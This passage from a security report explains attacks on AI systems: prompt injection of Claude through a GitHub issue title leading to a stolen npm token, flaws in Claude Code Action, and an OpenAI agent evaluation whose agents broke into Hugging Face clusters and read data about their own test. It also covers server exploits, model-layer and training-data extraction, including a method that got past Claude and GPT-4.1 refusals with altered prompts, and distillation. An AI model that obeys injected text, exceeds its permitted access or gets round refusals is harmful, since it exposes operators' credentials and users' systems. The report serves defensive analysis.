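Keeping the title out of the prompt would have helped less. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) advise developers to put only the issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. The title then arrives as a tool result, but Ye and colleagues' tests suggest that the model may still follow instructions in it. An attacker can also keep trying, because opening an issue is free. If Claude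 followed the instructions in one crafted title in ten, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Removing Claude's access to the command line would have stopped this attack even if Claude had obeyed every issue title. An agent that sorts bug reports only needs to read files and make a few restricted calls to GitHub, which is all Khan would allow it. With only that access, a hijacked agent could still post a misleading comment, but it couldn't install the attacker's package. Cline has removed the AI jobs and says that any future ones will be read-only, with no shell access.

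Even if the attacker had taken over the issue job, Cline could have protected its credentials by not using the cache in the nightly job. Khan recommends this for every job that holds publishing credentials, although it adds a few minutes to each build. It was probably the easiest fix, but a developer reviewing the issue job alone had little reason to think of it, because the job's permissions looked modest and its access to the cache didn't depend on them.

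Separate accounts and package names for test releases would have limited the damage to people who had chosen the test version. Cline told Khan that its normal releases needed a developer's approval, but that rule applied only to Cline's own release jobs. Anyone with the npm token could publish directly to npm, as the intruder did.

Cline has since replaced its permanent npm token with OIDC (OpenID Connect), which gives a job a short-lived credential after it proves its identity. A credential stolen in early February would have expired long before the 17th. An attacker running code inside the release job could probably still publish during that run, so Cline also needed to stop using the cache in that job.

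Cline's last opportunity to prevent the February release was to try the old npm token after deleting it. A successful login would have exposed the mistake at once. Rizwan says that Cline now checks each revocation by testing the credential itself. The company is also setting up a formal process for vulnerability reports, which might have prevented the whole incident if it had existed on 1 January.

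### Where the promptware kill chain fits

A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for ways to stop it at each one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven stages for "promptware", its term for prompts that act like malware. Attackers may skip or combine stages. The paper covers 36 incidents and studies up to January 2026, so it doesn't include Cline.

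| Stage | What it means in the paper | What happened or could have happened at Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context. | The job puts the issue title in Claude's prompt. |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its refusals. | None needed, because installing a package is a routine request. |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt makes the model explore the system it runs in. | None needed, because the attacker can read Cline's job files on GitHub. |
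| Persistence | The prompt survives in the assistant's memory or in documents it retrieves. | Planted files survive in the cache, but as ordinary code. |
| Command and control | The hijacked assistant keeps fetching new instructions. | No evidence of this. |
| Lateral movement | The prompt spreads to other agents, users or applications. | Ordinary code moves from the issue job to the nightly job. |
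| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the intended harm. | Claude runs the attacker's code. The theft and the release come later. |

The framework describes the injection well but not the rest of the attack. Brodt and colleagues treat running code as a final objective and note that it may start a separate, conventional kill chain. By that definition, the promptware part of the Cline chain had only two stages, the crafted title and the installation. The attacker then poisoned the cache, stole the credentials and published the release without using a language model again.

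"Privilege escalation" fits the incident worst. In the paper, the term means overcoming a model's refusals, but Claude had no reason to refuse an ordinary installation. The attacker gained new privileges without a jailbreak, when the planted files reached the nightly job.

This also affects how the paper measures the growth of promptware. Brodt and colleagues report that attacks had two or three stages in 2023 and as many as five by 2024. Their count of attacks with at least four stages differs between the abstract (21), the introduction (15) and the results table (22). A two-stage attack would count the same as a 2023 demonstration in which hidden text in an image changed a chatbot's answer. EchoLeak counts as four stages, partly because the paper treats an email waiting in a mailbox as persistence. The number of stages is therefore a poor guide to the damage an attack can do. Brodt and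 colleagues acknowledge that severity depends on what the hijacked application can do. Their advice to assume that an injection will succeed and to limit its consequences applies well to Cline.

### The same weakness in AI developers' own tools

Cline had turned off a safeguard in Anthropic's component, but projects that kept it on were exposed too. In June 2026, RyotaK's *Poisoning Claude Code* described a flaw in Claude Code Action that could let an attacker take over any repository that used it, including Anthropic's own. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* explains that an attacker could pass the permission check by registering a bot, then use an injection to steal OIDC tokens and gain write access. Cline had adopted OIDC to avoid keeping a permanent npm token, but short-lived tokens are still useful to an attacker who can use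 them immediately.

eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* says that, in the worst case, an attacker could have put malicious code into Claude Code Action itself and reached the projects that depend on it. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days of the report. The Hacker News (2026) adds that many projects had copied an unsafe example job, in which Claude posted summaries of its work on a public page. An attacker could have used those summaries to exfiltrate data. RyotaK notes that attackers were already exploiting variants of the unsafe settings before he published.

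Wang and colleagues searched for similar flaws in 13,392 GitHub jobs that use AI components. After manual review, they judged 496 of them (3.7%) exploitable. One was in the repository for OpenAI's Codex, where a job put the title and text of any user's issue into a prompt and used the model's answer to label the issue. OpenAI acknowledged the report. Another was an official example for Google's Gemini CLI, which Google has fixed.

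In 393 of the 496 jobs, unlike in Cline's, the AI component only returned text, and an ordinary script acted on it. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the jobs could lead an attacker to publishing credentials, so the 3.7% isn't an estimate of how many projects could suffer the same theft. The study does show the value of safe defaults. Of the 881 jobs in which a stranger's text could reach an AI component, 335 had an effective access check built into the component, and only 56 had one that the project's developers had added.

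In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked real jobs in temporary GitHub repositories. They tested tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and at least one severe attack worked on each. All the jobs ran without human approval, and the researchers had changed the Gemini job so that it exposed secrets to outside contributions. The results therefore apply to those settings and not to every project that uses the tools.

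In some of the attacks, an outsider's pull request added a file such as CLAUDE.md, where a project's developers normally leave instructions for the agent. The job downloaded the proposed changes before the review, and the agent's software loaded the file and presented it to the model as the developers' instructions. The attack therefore didn't require the model to mistake a stranger's text for trusted instructions. A project can prevent this by loading such files only from its approved code.

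Isbarov and colleagues also compared their results with those from three simulators that researchers use to test agents. Of 69 possible attack routes, 14 worked on GitHub. AgentDojo predicted four of those 14, and the other two simulators predicted none. In one case, the real job had left a GitHub credential in a settings file, but the simulated command line had no such file. A simulator that didn't reproduce GitHub's shared cache would likewise have missed the route from Cline's issue job to its publishing credentials.

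## Hugging Face, July 2026: a dataset that ran code on the servers

Hugging Face runs a public site where people share AI models, datasets and small applications called Spaces. Its servers process datasets that strangers upload. In July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to run code on one of those servers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intruders were its own agents, running in a security evaluation. The dataset worked without any language model reading it, unlike the crafted issue title that could have started the Cline attack, which had to get Claude to install a package.

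### From the dataset to the internal clusters

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to two weaknesses in how the company processed datasets: a loader that could run external code and a template flaw in a dataset's configuration. Hugging Face published a more detailed timeline on 27 July. According to a summary by the security company Elastic, the intruder first used a data file to read other files on the worker (the program that processes datasets), then used a template to run code there.

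The data file exploited a feature of HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers. An HDF5 file can keep its numbers in a separate file and give only that file's location, which is convenient for very large datasets. If an attacker gives the location of a private file on the worker, the loader reads that file as if it belonged to the dataset. The intruder used this to get the worker's source code and the secrets stored in its settings. The source code probably helped with the next step, because it would show how the worker handled a dataset's configuration.

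A template is a text with gaps for software to fill, like a standard letter. In Jinja2, the template language involved, a gap can also contain an expression for the software to evaluate. Filling a template *T* with values *v* can be written as

output = render(*T*, *v*).

If the developer writes *T* and a stranger supplies only *v*, the stranger's text just fills a gap. But a stranger who can write part of *T* can add expressions that the software will evaluate, and in an unrestricted template these can call Python functions that run commands. SQL injection comes from the same kind of mistake, and the fix is similar. The developer can either keep outside text in *v* or restrict what expressions can do.

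In the earlier account, both weaknesses allowed code to run, but in Elastic's summary of the later one, the first weakness only exposed files. The later account is probably more accurate, since Hugging Face had investigated for another eleven days by then.

The worker ran under Kubernetes, a system that runs isolated programs on shared machines (nodes) managed in groups (clusters). The intruder used the worker to gain control of a node and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and clusters. It used them over a weekend to enter several internal clusters.

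Fortune (2026) reports that the intruder took 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of two or three a minute, and that most of them failed. Hugging Face told Fortune that AI agents let an attacker test far more paths and replace failed ones faster. Defences that only make an attack tedious are therefore less effective against such an intruder.

### What the intruder reached

Hugging Face first reported that the intruder had accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials used by its services, and it was still checking for effects on customers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) gives the later findings. The intruder accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two sets of hacking problems for testing AI models. It also read operational records of searches on the dataset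 server. No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or software packages were affected.

Hugging Face also found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it checked its published packages and container images (ready-to-run copies of its software). The packages matter most to AI developers, because many install Hugging Face's libraries. A malicious release could have run code on their systems, as the unauthorised Cline release did on its users' computers.

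Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against reading too much into these findings. Finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruder couldn't have published one, and data may have left even though the logs show no signs of bulk copying. The finding about packages is firmer because Hugging Face can compare a package with a known good copy, while the finding about data depends on how complete the logs are.

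The small loss is also weak evidence of how well the internal defences would have withstood another intruder, because these agents were interested in material about their own test. A thief with the same credentials who wanted customers' private models might have taken much more.

### How Hugging Face found and stopped it

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts taken together revealed the intrusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig attributes the detection to monitoring for unusual behaviour inside the infrastructure rather than to defences at its edge. That is plausible, because uploading a dataset to Hugging Face is routine, but a dataset worker usually has no reason to collect cloud credentials.

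The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Running the model on its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

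That advice is sensible, but an attacker can write text into the log. The log contained decoy activity, which the analysis had to separate from real damage. An attacker could also plant instructions for the model that reads the log, so a human investigator should check the model's important conclusions against the original records.

Hugging Face closed the two paths that let a dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on what can start in its clusters. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the response was slower on the weekend of the attack. Of these measures, only closing the two paths deals with the crafted dataset itself, while the others would also help against an intruder who ran code on a worker another way.

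### Why AI platforms run strangers' code

A platform such as Hugging Face has to open files sent by strangers. Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, points out that both entry points were convenience features. He argues that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment and needs the same controls as a build pipeline. The platform could, for example, open each dataset on a temporary machine with no useful credentials and no connection to internal systems. A malicious dataset could still run code there, but an attacker would have little to steal.

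Models carry similar risks. Many consist of weights and a configuration file, and those with designs that the standard software doesn't support also include Python code. The configuration file specifies which code the software should use. The `trust_remote_code` setting in Hugging Face's libraries is supposed to keep such code from running unless the user allows it.

Attackers can exploit users who allow remote code to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports research by the security company JFrog on fake models that an AI agent published in November 2026. One looked like a version of Meta's Llama, but its configuration pointed to a program that stole credentials. With `trust_remote_code` on, the program ran before the software had read any weights. The agent became the first victim when it tested the model and published its own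 keys. A second fake model had no weights at all, and Hugging Face's site showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

Turning the setting off hasn't always helped. In July 2026, the security company Zafran described flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models with about seven million downloads a month. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the library checked for outside code at one point and loaded it at another. In one flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, the loader looked for a file named `None.py` if the user hadn't chosen custom code. The check didn't cover that file, so an attacker only had to name a malicious file `None.py`.

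Another flaw, rated 7.5, depended on timing. The library requested the configuration twice, about 0.3 seconds apart, and checked only the first copy. An attacker could publish a harmless configuration and replace it between the two requests. Suppose people start 100,000 first-time downloads of a popular model each day. A single switch would catch, on average,

(100,000 / 86,400) × 0.3 ≈ 0.35

of them, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Ten switches would catch three or four. An attacker can't choose the victims this way, but could restore the harmless version after each switch and leave little for a later visitor to notice.

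Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a fixed version, Diffusers 0.38.0, on 1 May. The fix moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. This is sound because the library now checks the same code it is about to run. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, which the company has acknowledged.

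### Requests that could take over a model server

A model server is the program that loads a model and answers requests. It has to read the weights, so an attacker who runs code there may be able to copy them. RAND covers such attacks in its entry on flaws in machine-learning software. An early example was ShellTorch, a group of flaws in the model server TorchServe that was disclosed in 2023. TorchServe's management interface was open to the network by default, and an attacker could make it load a malicious model from an outside address.

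Researchers have since found serious flaws in two other popular servers, vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the details for vLLM, and *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the severity of the main Triton flaw.

| Server | Faulty component | What the attacker sends | Severity | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Video processing | A link to a malicious video | 9.8 | 0.14.1 |
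| Triton | Python backend, which runs models written in Python | A series of crafted requests | 8.1 | 25.07 |

The vLLM attack combined two errors. The server's video decoder could write more data than fitted in the memory set aside for an image, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten can make the program run other code. Operating systems make this difficult by placing programs at random memory addresses, but vLLM's error messages for invalid images included a memory address that the attacker could use to work out the others needed for the attack.

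Like the dataset, the video is a crafted input that does its damage before it reaches the model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that the server fetches and processes the video automatically, so no employee has to open it. A default vLLM installation required no login, and even a server with an access key could process a malicious request before checking the key. Servers that didn't run a video model were unaffected.

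The Triton attack, described in Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, also began with a revealing error message. Triton's Python backend exchanges data between two processes through a region of memory with a private name, and an oversized request produced an error that included this name. Triton also lets users specify a memory region by name for their own data, but it didn't check that the region was theirs. An attacker could therefore supply the private name and read or change the backend's internal messages.

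Wiz says the attacker could then take over the server, steal its models and alter their answers, but it withheld the final steps. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2025) supports the claim that a takeover is possible. It describes a related Triton flaw from a hacking contest. Combined with other flaws, this one let an attacker run code with full administrator rights without logging in.

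These findings don't show that anyone has stolen a model this way. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), lists no exploitation of the main Triton flaw. CISA recorded the assessment on 6 August 2025, two days after Wiz and NVIDIA disclosed the flaw, so it is only weak evidence about what happened later.

An AI developer usually puts other software between its users and its model servers. That software could easily block the Triton attack, because ordinary customers don't need to name regions of the server's memory. It would help less against the vLLM attack if the developer offers video analysis, because a request containing the malicious link looks like any other customer's request. The developer would have to decode the video on a separate machine that can't read the weights, then pass only the resulting images to the model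 server.

Some flaws expose data without letting an attacker run code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists a calculation error that could put one user's answer into another user's response when vLLM processed their requests together, even if the model itself behaved correctly.

### What a patch can fix

A programmer can repair the vLLM decoder by making it compare the size of each image with the space available. If an image needs *n* bytes and the decoder has set aside *b*, the rule is

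*n* ≤ *b*.

An image that breaks the rule is rejected, whatever it shows and however many times the attacker changes it. Developers have no equivalent rule for a language model because, as David C pointed out, the model doesn't separate instructions from data, so an attacker can keep rewording a malicious instruction.

Repairs to ordinary software often miss something too. After vLLM's developers removed memory addresses from its error messages, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) reported in June that newer parts of the server still revealed them. OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) rates the severity of the remaining leak at 5.3, much lower than the original attack, because an address alone doesn't let anyone run code. At least three more fixes in vLLM's list of advisories missed similar code or could be bypassed. In one case, a new component fetched images from any URL, although the developers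 had already fixed the same kind of error elsewhere three times.

Triton also needed further repairs. In September 2025, GCVE (2025) listed another flaw in its Python backend, which let an attacker run commands through a model's name. A patch can permanently close the path it covers, but developers still have to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program and avoid repeating it in new features.

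Companies also have to install the patches. Red Hat found no alternative to the vLLM patch that met its standards for practicality and stability, so a company with a video model had to upgrade or stop offering video. NVIDIA released the Triton patch 81 days after Wiz reported the flaw, though the public didn't know about the flaw during that time.

A patch can't remove the risk from features that are meant to run strangers' code. If a researcher turns on `trust_remote_code` for a malicious model, the software runs the attacker's program, as designed. In 2025, vLLM had a separate flaw that let such code run even with the setting off. Its developers could fix that flaw without changing what happens when the setting is on. An AI developer that needs to test outside models can run them on an isolated machine, away from its own weights and credentials.

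## Queries that extract the model or its training data

An attacker can extract valuable information from an AI system by sending it questions as an ordinary customer and keeping the answers. Unlike the attacks on vLLM and Triton, this does not require programming errors in the software around the model. Researchers have used this method to calculate one layer of a model's weights and recover passages of its training data. Anthropic accuses rival companies of using it on a much larger scale to train their own models on Claude's answers.

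### How output scores reveal a layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, calculated weights from the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The model's earlier layers reduce the whole context to a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector, where *h* is the model's width. The last layer then multiplies this vector by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

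*z* = *W* · *g*(*p*),

where *p* is the prompt, *g*(*p*) its hidden vector and *z* the list of *l* scores. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

The list *z* is therefore long, but only *h* of its numbers can vary independently. Suppose an attacker sends *n* prompts and puts the resulting lists side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. Then *Q* = *W* · *H*, where the columns of *H* are the *n* hidden vectors, and

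rank(*Q*) ≤ *h*.

The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. It rises with each new prompt until it reaches *h*, then stops, so an attacker who sends slightly more than *h* prompts learns the width.

A toy model with five words and a width of two shows how this works.

| Word | Row of *W* (secret) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
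|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| runs | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| sleeps | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| and | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 5 |

The hidden vectors for the three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0), but the attacker sees only the scores. Every score for prompt 3 is twice the matching score for prompt 2 minus the matching score for prompt 1. The scores for a fourth prompt could also be computed from those for the first two, so the width is two.

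In a real model, rounding errors keep such relations from holding exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which factors *Q* as *U* · Σ · *V*ᵀ. Σ contains the singular values, which measure how much of *Q* lies in each independent direction. In the toy case they are about 16.5, 3.6 and 0. In a real model the zeros become very small numbers, so the attacker looks for the point where the values suddenly drop.

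The same calculation recovers the layer. The product *U* · Σ, cut down to the first *h* columns, equals *W* · *G* for some unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*. In the toy case, the first two columns of scores are already one such version of *W*. The attacker can't tell which version the developer has, because

(*W* · *G*) · (*G*⁻¹ · *g*) = *W* · *g*,

so a model with the altered layer and correspondingly altered hidden vectors would give exactly the same scores.

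### What it cost to attack OpenAI's models

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five likeliest tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, with which customers could raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers added a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five beside the token *R* that was already the likeliest. If *y* is the reported log probability, then for each of the four tokens

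*z_i* − *z_R* = *y_i* − *y_R* − *B*.

Each query therefore revealed four scores, measured relative to *R*. For a model with a width of 1,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000, extracting the whole layer would take about 1,000 × 50,000 / 4 = 12.5 million queries, which cost little because they are very short. Finding only the width costs even less, because the attacker needs scores for only slightly more than 1,000 of the tokens.

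| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission in advance and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The paper's text describes the full attack as working on all five models, but according to a note to its results, the researchers ran it only on ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights. On those two, the typical error per weight was below 0.0007 after they allowed for *G*. The researchers deleted the data afterwards.

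OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the attack. Carlini and colleagues say only that the changes are defences like those proposed in their paper, which make the attack harder or more expensive.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, which had 65 billion parameters, it had 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. The earlier layers are much harder to extract because the attack relies on the scores being a simple product of *W* and the hidden vector, and those layers contain non-linear steps. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer and no immediate practical use for the layer itself. The width has some value to a rival as a clue to the model's size, and OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish it for the two GPT-3.5 models.

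*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other individual parts of models that researchers have stolen, such as the method a model uses to pick its next token. The paper itself studies the theory of stealing whole models that are much simpler, including one that Claude Shannon used in 1951. RAND's experts disagreed about extraction, but both sides could have been right, since stealing one layer of ada cost $4 and nobody had a method for stealing the rest.

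### Making ChatGPT repeat its training data

A model's weights also contain some of its training text word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested how much of this text an outsider could extract. They counted an extraction as successful when a model produced at least 50 consecutive tokens that exactly matched its training data. For ChatGPT, whose training data is secret, they compared the output with nine terabytes of public text collected for training other models.

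ChatGPT, then running on gpt-3.5-turbo, at first seemed to reveal almost no training data. When given random snippets to continue, it responded like a chat assistant, and only 0.02% of the tokens it produced were part of a copied passage, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training. Nasr and colleagues then found that ChatGPT sometimes stopped responding like a chat assistant when asked to repeat a single word forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then began producing other text, most of it nonsense but some of it copied from the training data.

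"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" describes an attack that made ChatGPT output its training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever. With $200 of queries, the attack recovered more than 10,000 different passages. The longest had over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Others contained code, poems and a bitcoin address. Of 15,000 outputs checked for personal details, 16.9% contained details that also appeared in public text, such as an email address or phone number. Repeating "company" produced training data 164 times as often as repeating "know".

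These counts are probably too low. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, compared with 70 in their own collection. Their estimate for an attacker with a much larger budget is less certain. A standard statistical method gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token passages, but the same method had badly underestimated the total for an open model. By comparing ChatGPT with that model and assuming the two behave alike, they estimated hundreds of millions of passages, or about a gigabyte.

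Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. In their note on the disclosure, they said they considered publication safe by then but didn't describe what OpenAI had changed. The attack hadn't worked on any other commercial model they tried. A developer can easily block requests to repeat a word, but the memorised text stays in the model's weights, and a different request could extract it.

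### Whole books from later models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted training text from deployed models by asking for it, as they report in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, told it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers randomly altered the instruction, for example by changing capitals or substituting look-alike characters, and sent many versions until one worked.

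They measured success as

recall = *m* / |*B*|,

where |*B*| is the length of the book in words and *m* is the number of words that the model reproduced in order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The best single runs on the first Harry Potter book gave these results.

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
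| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, but it may still have memorised the rest. The models also reproduced far less of most other books than of Harry Potter. The researchers tried 13 books, including two out of copyright, and most runs recovered no more than 10% of the text, though Claude reproduced over 94% of four books. No model could continue a control novel published in July 2025, after all four had been trained, so it is very unlikely that the models were inventing plausible text that happened to match.

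The method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so the experiment did not measure rates for the models in use at the end of 2026.

Most of the text these two studies recovered was already public, so a rival developer would gain little from it beyond hints about which data a company had used. The main risk to the developer is legal. Ahmed and colleagues note that in two American copyright cases, the judges observed that the writers who sued hadn't shown the models could reproduce their works. The risk to secrets would be greater if a company trained a model on its own internal documents or its customers' data and then let outsiders query it. But neither attack would give a thief much control over which secret comes out, because the attack on the books needs a known opening line and most of what the ChatGPT attack recovers is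 random.

### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. If the teacher gave answer *y_i* to prompt *x_i*, the student's training adjusts its weights θ to reduce

*L*(θ) = −Σ log *P*_θ(*y_i* | *x_i*),

which falls as the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, and needs only the text of the answers, so the restrictions that stop the attack on the last layer don't affect it.

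Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. One of the companies, MiniMax, moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

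More accusations came in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers distillation among other abuses. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for individual companies.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
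| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named again |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

Anthropic also named Xiaomi and SenseTime in September.

Much of the alleged effort went into getting Claude's reasoning, which teaches a student model more than an answer alone. In February, Anthropic said DeepSeek had prompted Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. This reconstruction may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from it. According to Infobae, Alibaba's accounts added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and the company used the results to train its Qwen models. That instruction is a crafted input in the sense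 used here, although it produced only text.

### How good the evidence is

Anthropic attributes the February campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence". It cites IP addresses, payment methods, request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies that saw the same activity, but it published none of the underlying records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in the same post it uses the accusations to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

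Other American developers have made similar reports. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect answers, and Google documented attempts on Gemini. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) quotes the advisory's estimate of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own reports, so the advisory may not be fully independent evidence, but it makes the accusations harder to dismiss as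 one company's invention.

The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Alibaba had not responded to an earlier accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and said that distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but the dispute is about fraudulent accounts and breaches of Anthropic's terms, which Tian's point doesn't address. SenseTime was on Anthropic's list three months later.

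The case is weakest on how much the copying helped. Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and the advisory calls distillation the core of their strategy. But a count of exchanges doesn't measure improvement. Measuring it would require training the same student model with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies have the models and data to do that. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more careful in April, saying that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

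### How a distilled copy differs from stolen weights

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between a high-fidelity copy of a model, which gives the same output as the original on every input, and a high-accuracy copy, which does as well as the original on some kind of task. Stealing the weights gives perfect fidelity immediately. Someone distilling a model aims for accuracy, and needs a capable model to start from, the computing power to train it, and engineers who know which questions to ask. The resulting copy may do well on the tasks its training covered and much worse on others.

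Distilling a model is possible with only customer accounts, whereas stealing its weights requires breaking into a protected system. RAND's hardware limit on outgoing data doesn't help against distillation, because the distiller collects the same outputs that the developer sells to customers. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges returned 4 KB of text, Anthropic would have sent about 600 GB to what looked like customers. That is more than half the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

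A developer can cut off a distiller's accounts but can't stop a thief from running stolen weights on his own computers. A distilled or stolen copy may lack the original's protections. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to retain its safeguards against uses such as building biological weapons. This is plausible because the distiller chooses which answers to train on and has little reason to include refusals. However, the distilled model can't learn about a dangerous subject from a model that refuses to answer questions on it. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, found its defences too strong and moved to an older model.

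### Why a single query looks legitimate

In Anthropic's example of the kind of prompt it saw, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data and full reasoning. Any business customer might write this. Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. GTG-1002's small hacking jobs posed the same problem for the defender, since each request was also reasonable by itself.

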